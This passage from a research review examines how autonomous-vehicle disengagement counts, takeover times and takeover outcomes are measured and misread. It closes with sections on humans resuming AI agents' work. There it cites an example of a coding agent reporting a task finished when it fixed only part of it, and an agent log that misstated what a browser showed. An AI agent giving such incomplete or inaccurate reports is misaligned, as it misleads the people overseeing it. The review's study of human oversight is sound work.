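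The early filings contain 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes, or one crash for every 127 disengagements. This ratio does not show how often a disengagement ends in a crash, because it is calculated from all the crashes, whether or not they involved a disengagement. Banerjee and colleagues describe the 42 crashes as the result of disengagements, but *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that only 23% of the crashes in those data involved one. That would be about 10 crashes, or one for every 550 disengagements.

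Song and colleagues examined 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car drove itself until the collision or until a disengagement just before it. Only 24% involved a disengagement. The most typical pattern was a collision after the self-driving car had stopped, and 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions. A safety driver has little reason to take over from a car stopped at a red light, so disengagement counts do not help predict this kind of crash.

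They also found that when a disengagement appeared in a crash report, a collision immediately followed 68% of the time. The sample contains only crashes and leaves out the thousands of disengagements after which the driver carried on, so this figure is not the risk of crashing after a disengagement.

Comparing companies is also difficult. In the filings to November 2016, Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate of the companies with substantial testing, but also the most crashes, with 25 of the 42. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together reported 3,427 disengagements and no crashes. However, they drove only 4,331 miles between them, while Waymo drove more than a million. At Waymo's crash rate, they would be expected to have about 0.1 crashes, so their records don't show that disengagements prevent crashes.

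Changes in mileage also distort the correlation between crashes and disengagements over time. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both rose with the miles driven. If a company drives five times as far in June as in January, it will probably have more of both in June. The two counts would be correlated even if a car's disengagement rate were unrelated to its chance of crashing.

Banerjee and colleagues found that Cruise was 238 times worse than Waymo on disengagements per mile and 214 times worse on crashes per mile. The similarity of these ratios is not evidence of a link between disengagements and crashes, because they calculated the crash rates from the disengagement rates. They divided each company's disengagements per mile by its disengagements per crash, which was 18 for Waymo and 20 for Cruise, so the two ratios had to be nearly the same.

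A better test would compare separately measured crash and disengagement rates on similar roads. For 2015 to 2019, Song and colleagues report 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, a rate about 4.5 times as high. In Hong and colleagues' data for 2018 and 2019, Cruise's disengagement rate was only about 1.5 times Waymo's. Cruise was also testing on San Francisco streets, and two companies on different roads are not enough to establish a relationship between disengagements and crashes.

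The relationship between disengagements and crashes also need not be the same everywhere. Bad software should increase both, while a very cautious safety driver should increase disengagements but reduce crashes. The early evidence therefore gives little support for using the disengagement rate to forecast crashes.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that the federal crash database for automated vehicles does not include miles driven, so it does not give crash rates on its own. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which allowed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to calculate that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Other companies do not share their mileage, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for them.

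### Fewer takeovers, more human time

A count of takeovers also leaves out how long the person stays in control. For a full manual takeover,

share of time under human control = takeovers per minute × average minutes per takeover

The number of takeovers can therefore fall while the person does more of the work. In *AURA*, for example, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) ran a sidewalk delivery robot's software on 29 recorded scenes, with an automatic judge in place of a live operator. The judge triggered a takeover when the robot's planned path overlapped an obstacle or left the route the human wanted. The researchers then varied how long each takeover lasted.

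| Length of each takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 second | 9.1 | 14.9% |
| 2 seconds | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 seconds | 5.9 | 28.0% |

The software was the same in every row. Takeovers fell by two thirds because the robot cannot trigger a new one while a person is already steering, but the share of time a person spent steering more than quadrupled.

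How people intervene also affects the results. In the three-second condition, Ma and colleagues also let the simulated operator draw a path on the screen for the robot to follow, instead of steering it. Takeovers rose to 8.5 per minute, but the share of time under human control fell to 9.7%. Counting only takeovers would make drawing a path look worse than steering. These results are simulated, and real operators would not all intervene for exactly three seconds.

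The measures can also move together. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) had people supervise robots on eight tasks, such as hanging up a mug, and retrained the robots on the corrections after each round. Over four rounds, takeovers per attempt fell by 63%, the share of time under human control by 70%, and the total duration of takeovers per attempt by 72%. When the robots worked without help, they succeeded in 94% of attempts, compared with 26% before the corrections. That separate test is much stronger evidence of improvement than the takeover count alone. But the operators had to watch the robots throughout, and none of the takeover figures includes that time.

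California's mileage figures had the same gap, because they covered only the miles in self-driving mode. If a safety driver takes over before a difficult junction and drives by hand for the next two miles, the company reports at most one disengagement, and its mileage excludes the hardest part of the trip. Another driver might give control back to the car straight after the junction and have to take over again at the next one. The second trip would have a worse rate even though the car drove more of it.

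### Where the rate is still useful

Miles per disengagement is most useful when one company tracks its own cars over a fixed route under a fixed reporting rule. Engineers could send each new software version around the same city loop at the same times of day, give the safety drivers the same instructions, and count every disengagement. Differences in route or reporting would then not affect the comparison. A sudden rise in disengagements would be a good reason to hold back a release, even before anyone knew the cause.

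The people supervising need to stay the same too, or at least rotate evenly between versions. Ai and colleagues had three operators supervise a robot hanging up mugs. In the first round, before any retraining, one operator was in control for 35% of the time and the other two for about 16%. Changing safety drivers could similarly affect a car's disengagement rate.

The company also needs enough disengagements to compare two versions. If disengagements fall from 10 to 5 over the same number of miles, chance could easily explain the drop. But under the Poisson model, a difference as large as 30 to 15 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. As the software improves, the company has to drive further to record that many disengagements. At one per 10,000 miles, it would need about 300,000 miles on the old version and another 300,000 on the new one to detect a halving. A company that releases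 new software every few weeks may never drive that far on a single version.

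## How long people take to resume control

Disengagement counts don't show how quickly the driver took over. Researchers have mostly measured this in driving simulators, where they can safely put dozens of people through the same near-collision.

### A takeover in the simulator

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, describe a typical experiment with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology. Each driver practised for ten minutes and then went through the same sequence nine times:

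1. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. Meanwhile the driver watched a blue box move around a screen and, in the harder versions of the task, pressed a button when it returned to where it had been one or two moves earlier.
2. After 30 to 60 seconds, at a random moment, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!". A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, or about 190 metres.
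3. The driver abandoned the task and steered or braked, which marked the end of the takeover time.
4. The driver changed lanes, passed the crash, moved back and returned control to the car.
5. The driver rated how satisfied and how worried they had felt, and stated how much more or less time they would have liked.

The nine runs combined three levels of traffic with three levels of difficulty in the box task. The researchers varied the order between drivers so that practice would not favour any one combination.

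### Starting and stopping the clock

ISO 21959, an international document on human performance in automated driving, defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. According to the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with their hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the driver first deliberately controls the car, usually detected by the 2-degree steering or 10% braking threshold. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because physical readiness may be largely a reflex, and the time it takes varies little between situations.

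The thresholds only roughly indicate a deliberate decision. A driver who grabs the wheel in a hurry might turn it by 2 degrees without meaning to, while one who looks up, sees a clear road and decides to carry on might not reach either threshold. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) discusses Bosch's first California report, which similarly explained that a driver can resume control without any measurable input.

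The definition of takeover time can change the result by a factor of several. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which drivers were reading a magazine when they were asked to take control. They looked back at the road after about 1.3 seconds but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

### Volunteers and test drivers

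*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, based on 129 studies with 4,556 participants. That figure comes from 520 group averages, each for one set of experimental conditions, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Drivers averaged 0.87 seconds in one study where they only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign. The drivers who averaged 19.79 seconds had a 60-second countdown.

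Test drivers in California were much faster, taking a mean of 1.14 seconds to resume control across 1,143 cases at four companies. The company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed these cases in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. The state's early annual reports had to include the time a driver took to resume control, as Dinges and Durisek (2019) explain in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*.

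The test drivers were trained and already watching the road. At Delphi, they kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on a switch that cut power to the automated controls. Many of the simulator volunteers, by contrast, were reading, typing or watching a video when the takeover request came.

Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough estimate of this effect. For an urgent takeover with an audible warning, it predicts that a Level 3 user doing a visual task will take 2.15 seconds and a Level 2 driver without one will take about 1.5 seconds, which is much closer to the California figure. Practice could explain the remaining difference, because people in these studies took over about a second faster the second time.

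California's measurements may also have started later than those in simulator studies. The state measured from when the driver "was alerted" to a technology failure until the driver assumed manual control. Dixit, Chand and Nair interpret this as excluding the time it took to notice the alert, which simulator studies include. But "was alerted" could also mean the moment the alarm sounded, and Lv and colleagues found that the companies did not adequately explain how they logged the times. Takeovers that drivers started themselves had no alert. Nissan recorded these as taking zero seconds, which would lower any average that included them.

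Lv and colleagues give these times for system-detected failures in the first reports:

| Company | Average takeover time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.84 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0.86 seconds | 7.95 seconds |
| Nissan | under 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Delphi | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| Volkswagen | 3.06 seconds | 21 seconds |

Volkswagen's average leaves out three entries, of 29, 737 and 14,284 seconds. The last is nearly four hours, so it can hardly be a reaction time. Including all three would raise the average from about 3 seconds to at least a minute. The 29-second entry could be a real but very slow takeover, and the published figures include no reason for treating it as an outlier but not the 21-second entry.

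Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz reacted more slowly as their company's cars covered more miles, and suggested that the drivers were coming to trust the cars. The correlations were weak, at 0.16 and 0.12, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times at either company.

### The slow tail

Takeover times are typically right-skewed. Most people respond within a few seconds, but a small number take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier work in which takeovers without time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. If a car gives every driver the same amount of time to take over, the slowest drivers are the ones who run out.

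The table shows three invented groups of drivers, each with a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Times in the symmetric group follow a bell curve. Times in the two skewed groups follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

| Group | Standard deviation | Median | Not acted after 5 seconds | Not acted after 7 seconds | Not acted after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
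| Symmetric | 1.3 seconds | 2.72 seconds | 4.0% | 0.05% | almost none |
| Skewed | 1.3 seconds | 2.45 seconds | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Skewed, wider spread | 2.0 seconds | 2.19 seconds | 10.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

If drivers have seven seconds to take over, about 1 in 2,000 would run out of time in the symmetric group, compared with 1 in 100 in the skewed group with the same mean and standard deviation. The group with the wider spread has the shortest median takeover time but also the most drivers who run out of time. A carmaker that chose between two warning signals by median takeover time could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

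Drivers also need time to avoid the obstacle after their first input. The 2026 review cites an experiment in which drivers needed at least four more seconds to keep collisions below a chosen rate. A seven-second budget would then leave at most three seconds for that first input, and about a third of drivers in the skewed group with the smaller spread take longer than that.

Experiments are poorly suited to measuring the slowest drivers. Many have only about 20 participants. If 1 driver in 100 takes more than seven seconds, a study in which 20 people each take over once has an 18% chance of including such a driver. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the published averages leave out people who never reacted, and that the time available before a collision limits how long a takeover can take.

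Groups with longer average times also tended to have larger standard deviations (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of the spread. But Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data, because crashes may depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### What slows people down

To estimate the effect of each factor, Zhang and colleagues compared average takeover times between conditions within the same study.

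| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 seconds |
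| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 seconds |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 seconds |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover far more than watching a film on a mounted screen, probably because the driver has to put the phone down and move their arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Tasks that occupied only the driver's ears or mind had no significant association with takeover time. Using sound or vibration in the request helps because a driver looking elsewhere can easily miss a visual signal.

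Drivers have more to check before acting when there is traffic. In one experiment cited in the 2026 review, young drivers who were not on the phone took an average of 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds. Older drivers in the experiment took about as long as younger ones, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across the literature.

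Comparing takeover times across studies can be misleading. Drivers who had to choose between braking and steering averaged 2.66 seconds to take over, while those who only had to keep the car in its lane averaged 3.43 seconds. Harder decisions probably don't make people faster, but the experiments that required them also tended to be more urgent.

### People with more time take longer

The largest increase in the table comes from the time budget. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. Takeover time therefore depends on both how quickly people can act and how quickly they think they need to.

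A short takeover time is therefore ambiguous, because the driver may have been alert or an emergency may have left no time to look around. So Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should not necessarily aim for a low mean takeover time and should focus on warning drivers earlier.

A longer time budget leaves drivers with more time after they take over, even if they take over more slowly. In an experiment cited in the 2026 review, drivers with a three-second budget took over in 2.07 seconds on average, which left them about 0.9 seconds. With a 15-second budget, they averaged 3.08 seconds and had about 11.9 seconds left.

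The review proposes that the outcome of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. The outcome combines safety with comfort and how drivers feel about the takeover. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, drivers overreact or crash. With a longer budget, they have time to understand the situation and the outcome improves. Beyond some point, extra time no longer makes the takeover safer, and the outcome slowly gets worse because the process becomes inefficient and drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

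The evidence for the rising part of the curve is much stronger than for the decline. The curve is a sketch without numbers, and the review calls for experiments to quantify it. Of the 11 studies it lists that recommended a time budget, eight recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one. Those eight could not have found the point at which more time becomes harmful. The best budget also seems to vary. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In another, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

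### Seven seconds in Delft

The Delft experiment tested whether giving drivers seven seconds to take over, a common choice, works equally well in different conditions. No driver crashed, but heavier traffic worsened all six measures, including how hard drivers braked and how close they came to a collision. A harder box task made drivers less satisfied and more worried, and brought them closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on braking or steering.

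Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and those who took longer to respond wanted more time. The researchers summarised this as

preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

A group with a median of two seconds would need about 7.9 seconds, and a group with a median of five seconds would need about 10.4.

The researchers also found that drivers did best when five or six seconds remained after their first input. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need, then add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with a 13% smaller average error. Oddly, because the buffer shrinks for predictions above three seconds, a driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds would get 8.4 seconds in total, while one predicted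 to need 2.9 would get 9.25.

A bigger problem is that every driver had the same seven-second budget, so only those who responded within one or two seconds had five or six seconds left. The experiment can't separate the benefit of having more time from the advantage of being a quick driver in an easy situation. It also couldn't test buffers longer than seven seconds, so it gives little evidence about when extra time stops helping.

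### Stepping in unasked

Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without a request from the car. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads, each with 20 seconds of video and vehicle data. About 60% of the clips showed a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a traffic light or similar control. Because these manoeuvres are ordinary, a raw takeover count is a poor measure of how often the system had a problem.

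The researchers then analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. The system had not asked the driver to take over, so there was no request from which to measure a response time. They instead timed the driver's actions relative to the moment the system switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, and the typical gap was less than a tenth of a second. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so this order does not show that the driver noticed a danger before the car did.

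To find out what prompted the more serious interventions, reviewers watched 749 clips with low safety margins, unusual vehicle motion or a strong driver response. In 43% of the clips, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. Sharp bends appeared in 16%, and another vehicle suddenly cut in front of the car in 11%. In 13%, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. The researchers selected the clips partly for how little time remained before a collision, so these shares don't describe takeovers in general.

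Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers step in when the car brakes less than a person would. They used a measure called looming, the speed at which the gap to the car ahead is closing divided by the size of the gap. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a looming value of 0.2 per second. They built a model of how people brake after taking control from 822 takeovers, and used it to predict what a human driver would have done during each second of assisted driving.

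The odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the prediction. This fits the idea that drivers intervene when the car gets closer than they would if they were driving. But adding this difference to a model that already included speed and looming barely improved its predictions, so it is of little use for forecasting individual takeovers.

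The danger often kept growing after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before, measured by the time left before impact at current speeds.

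## Whether the person who takes over succeeds

Takeover time ends with the driver's first steering or pedal input, before it is clear whether the driver will avoid the obstacle. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because people can get their hands back on the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road.

### Acting before looking

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) compared two groups of 20 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver repeatedly picked out the largest circle on a screen. Then an obstacle appeared in the lane together with a takeover request. In some scenarios, a faster car was also approaching from behind in the lane the driver needed to move into. One group had 8 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle, and the other had 5.5.

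The group with less time reacted sooner and more strongly, but had more collisions. Both groups took about the same time to look in a mirror, so the hurried drivers acted before they could have taken in the whole situation. Less time also makes a collision more likely however a driver behaves, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra collisions came from haste.

Reaction times can also stay the same while takeovers get worse. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, describe an earlier experiment in which a harder distracting task lowered the quality of takeovers without delaying when drivers put their hands back on the wheel. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react, and neither visibility nor the behaviour of the car ahead changed this significantly. But the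 time they needed to bring the situation under control depended on how closely they were following that car and how it accelerated.

### What each outcome measure misses

Researchers also score what the driver does after the first input. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and no accepted criterion for choosing among them. They warn that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions.

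Minimum time to collision is the lowest value reached by the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. It measures only how close the driver came to hitting that obstacle. In Schömig and colleagues' test, a driver could swerve two seconds after the request without checking the mirror, pull out about 13 metres in front of a faster car, and leave the lane with six seconds to spare. A second driver could look, brake to let the faster car pass, and change lanes 50 metres before the obstacle at 60 km/h, with three seconds to spare. The first driver would score twice as well despite pulling out so close to the other car.

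Liang and colleagues point out that a driver may also achieve a good minimum time to collision by slamming on the brakes. In a pilot study with six drivers, Schömig and colleagues compared an urgent warning tone with a soft chime. Drivers braked later and harder after the chime than after the urgent tone, but their minimum time to collision was about the same.

Peak braking would have shown that difference, since it measures how abruptly the driver slowed down. But drivers in these experiments often braked because it was the easiest way to switch the automation off. Hard braking can also be the right response when there is no safe gap in the next lane.

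A driver who brakes gently may still have taken over badly. Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019) summarises an experiment by Favaro and colleagues, who put 40 drivers in a simulator and made the self-driving system fail at 55 or 65 mph. More than three quarters of the drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking. A third of those drivers later said they had braked. Half of all participants reported not seeing the visual warning on the central console, although everyone received it along with a sound.

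Drivers' own accounts are a poor substitute for recorded data. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, the automation stepped in during most takeovers, but most participants thought they had handled the situation themselves.

Steering variability, usually measured as the standard deviation of the steering wheel angle, rises when a driver wobbles or overcorrects. It also rises during a necessary lane change, so the result depends on when measurement starts. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an experiment in which a mentally demanding task delayed the lane change, while a visually demanding one made steering less steady afterwards. Measuring only steering variability after the lane change would have missed the delay caused by the mental task.

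Lane position shows whether the car drifts. Drivers in the Mineta experiment drifted less at 55 mph than at 65, and those aged 55 and over drifted least of the three age groups. The experiment had only 40 people, so the age result is weak evidence that older drivers are safer. The choice of measure also matters, because ranking the age groups by reaction time might have put them in a different order. Lane position can also miss a danger, since a driver can stay centred in a lane that is blocked ahead.

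### How long the driving takes to settle

Gruden and colleagues analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments with 30 and 28 drivers. They divided the time after each takeover into short windows and treated a signal as stable once it no longer differed significantly from any later window.

| Signal | Time to stabilise after the driver took over |
|---|---|
| Braking, and how often the driver looked away from the road | about 2 seconds |
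| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | about 6 seconds |
| Steering variability | about 8 seconds |
| Speed | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Heart rate | more than 10 seconds |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | not within the period studied |

If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond and another 8 to steer steadily, they will still be steering unsteadily when they reach an obstacle seven seconds after the request. Heart rate and skin conductance returned to normal slowly, which suggests that a driver might still be under stress if a second emergency came soon after the first, though Gruden and colleagues didn't test this.

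The definition could not capture slower recoveries because the last window started only 12 seconds after the takeover. Some of the changes in speed and steering were also probably what the road required, since the drivers were taking over on a city route to deal with pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction, a school area and parking.

Other definitions give very different results. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments in which drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. For more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers in another study spent over 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane.

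### Who crashes

A collision is the clearest bad outcome, but most experiments produce too few collisions to compare. Schnebelen and colleagues chose a scenario in which they expected about half of the drivers to fail. Drivers read for six minutes while the car drove itself, then had eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were approaching in the only other lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. Of 113 drivers, 50 hit at least one vehicle.

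The 44% collision rate is weak evidence about ordinary roads because the researchers chose the scenario for its difficulty. The measure also groups a driver who merged comfortably with one who narrowly missed another car. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five of their original 118 participants for technical problems or for "improper" manoeuvres, such as losing control or not responding, so the rate may leave out some of the worst takeovers in the experiment.

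The drivers also took tests of memory, attention and coordination. Those who avoided a collision remembered longer sequences of squares on a grid, a test of spatial working memory. They also recalled more of the surrounding traffic correctly. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that working memory helped drivers understand the scene in the few seconds available. But drivers who were better at ignoring distractions crashed more, perhaps because they had ignored the road while they read.

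A statistical model using five of the 15 measures correctly classified 70.8% of drivers, compared with 56% for simply predicting that everyone would succeed. The model's real advantage is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the model from 32,767 combinations of measures using the same drivers. They checked it by shuffling the five chosen measures 10,000 times, but didn't repeat the search each time, so the check doesn't account for the luck involved in choosing. The difference in working memory would also no longer be significant on its own after correcting for the number of tests.

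### Half a second's notice

Even a driver with an excellent memory needs time to take over. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how two Level 2 cars steered themselves through bends at up to 120 km/h on a closed track in Chengdu. One car drifted out of its lane in three of six tests and the other in one.

Neither car issued a takeover request, so the researchers counted lane-departure warnings as requests. The first car gave its warning an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the second an average of 0.47 seconds before. At 120 km/h, a car travels 16 to 19 metres in that time. Each car also switched off lane keeping when it gave the warning. Even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' review needed an average of 0.69 seconds to take over, so a driver who waited for the warning would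 almost certainly still be reacting as the car crossed the line.

Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road and should not need the warning. But if a Level 3 car gave equally late requests, a log would still record each one as a handover made when the situation called for a person. The invented System A from earlier handed over in 45 of the 50 cases that needed a person. If 15 of those requests came half a second before the danger, its handover rate would still be 5% and it would still have five missed handovers, but people would have had enough time to respond in only 30 of the 50 cases.

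A failed takeover can look good if it is judged by takeover time alone. Li and colleagues describe a crash in October 2022 in which a Level 2 car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its driving assistance switched off completely, without warning, 1.75 seconds before the impact. The driver braked and steered one second after the switch-off, slightly faster than the average for California's test drivers, but the car still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

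Li and colleagues also estimate that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds of notice when the car is leaving its lane and 4.12 seconds when an obstacle is in the way. Neither figure is a sound minimum. They got 1.87 by adding the 0.47 seconds of warning that one car gave to the 1.40 seconds that remained, on average, when their test drivers intervened before obstacles the cars had missed. If the car had warned even later, the estimate of what drivers need would have been lower. The 4.12 figure replaces the 0.47 seconds with a 2.72-second average from the literature, and many drivers are slower than average.

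### An attempt at a standard test

Germany's car industry funded Schömig and colleagues to develop PADA-AD, a simulator test that different laboratories could run in the same way. The name stands for perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving. Each driver faces 12 takeovers in about 15 minutes on a three-lane motorway. Eight involve an obstacle that requires one or two lane changes, and in four of those eight a faster car is approaching from behind. The remaining four takeovers require no lane change, which stops drivers from learning to swerve whenever they hear the request.

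The obstacle and the other traffic appear only at the moment of the request, so drivers can't prepare by glancing up beforehand. Drivers always have eight seconds, because the 5.5-second version forced them to act before they could understand the scene. The test records reaction times, glances, peak braking, lane position, collisions and the driver's own rating of the danger.

Measuring takeovers can reveal fairly subtle differences between designs. When a flashing light in the wing mirror warned of approaching traffic, 20 drivers took over faster in the scenarios where that traffic mattered, but the light did not affect the quality of their takeovers.

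Schömig and colleagues intend the test mainly for comparing warning designs during development, not for approving a finished car. It has no overall pass mark, although the number of collisions can serve as an absolute measure. Twelve takeovers in a quarter of an hour give drivers far more practice than they would get on the road. Most importantly, drivers always get eight seconds, so the test measures how well they respond to a timely request. It cannot show whether a particular car would make the request only half a second before a crash.

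### Returning to an agent's unfinished work

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car. A driver who glances up and says "I'm ready" may only be cooperating with the request to take over. Similarly, someone can answer an AI agent's question without understanding what the agent has done.

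Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, give the example of someone who asks a coding agent to keep line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet, then leaves for a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. The user can easily find the right window, but also has to remember the request, notice what is missing and decide what to tell the agent next. Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose counting a return as successful when the user can say what the agent was meant to do, describe what it changed and choose a sensible next step. They have planned a study using this criterion but have not yet run it.

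Rebuilding context takes much longer than a driver's takeover. Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite 10,000 recorded programming sessions in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute of returning, even to their own work. An agent's user may never have seen the work before. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said such code "was a lot harder to understand because I didn't write it".

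The best parallel to a fast but poor takeover is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026). They first had 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent, with three tasks running at once. On one task, comparing the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. On another, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping basket when the browser showed two.

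The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, so a company that measured only response speed would have considered the new design a success. But their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface that the agent was right.

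Better presentation can improve accuracy on easier questions. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it spent its time and which files it produced. They answered faster with a purpose-built interface than with an ordinary dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. But knowing what an agent did is only part of judging whether it did the right thing.

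Good notes should also help, though the most detailed experiment on them tested AI agents taking over from other agents. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a second agent continue from the same files. The second agent received either the files alone or the files with the full log, a written summary, or structured notes on what had changed, which tests had run and what remained uncertain.

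The log and the notes cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59% compared with the files alone. The share of tasks solved rose by only 1 to 15 percentage points, and for two of the three models tested, the gains from notes could have been due to chance. When the second agent had only the files, it needed the most steps if it took over a repair begun after a failed test, because the files didn't show what had failed.

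People may need different notes from the ones that worked best for agents. The full log saved the most steps, but it brought the typical starting prompt to 87,000 characters, which would take a person about an hour to read. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study already found their agent's record of its actions too long and repetitive. KC and Budathoki's method would still suit an experiment with people, in which researchers could stop an agent at the same point for everyone, vary only the notes, and score each person by Hapuarachchi and Edwards' criterion.

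The driving figures don't apply to AI agents. A person reviewing a paused agent isn't steering a car, so eight seconds of unsteady steering has no counterpart. An agent can usually wait for an answer, so whether a handover comes too late depends mainly on what the person can still change. If the agent asks which customers should receive an email after emailing all of them, the user can't prevent the mistake, however long they have to answer.

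## How reporting incentives distort the driving numbers

California published each company's disengagement figures every year, and journalists used them to rank the companies. In February 2020 Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the American public. Some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion at the time, so companies had good reason to want a low count. They could lower it without making their cars safer, for instance by counting fewer events or driving on easier roads. The records often show that a figure changed for such a reason, but rarely show whether the company intended the change.

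### Definitions and labels

A company can lower its count by reading the reporting rule narrowly. Waymo reported 124 disengagements for a year in which its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times, and Apple's count fell sharply in 2018 when it changed its filter for which disengagements to report. Uber seems to have reported almost everything. Consumer Watchdog put Uber's total for the year to November 2018 at 70,165 interventions in 26,899 miles, or 2.6 per mile. Waymo reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for the same year, a rate nearly 29,000 times lower. Waymo's cars probably were much better than Uber's, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from differences in counting.

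Consumer Watchdog, a critic, gave Waymo a more flattering figure for that year than the company's own. It reported one takeover per 16,447 miles because it counted only the 76 times a test driver took control. Waymo's figure implies about 113 disengagements, so it presumably also included those that the car started.

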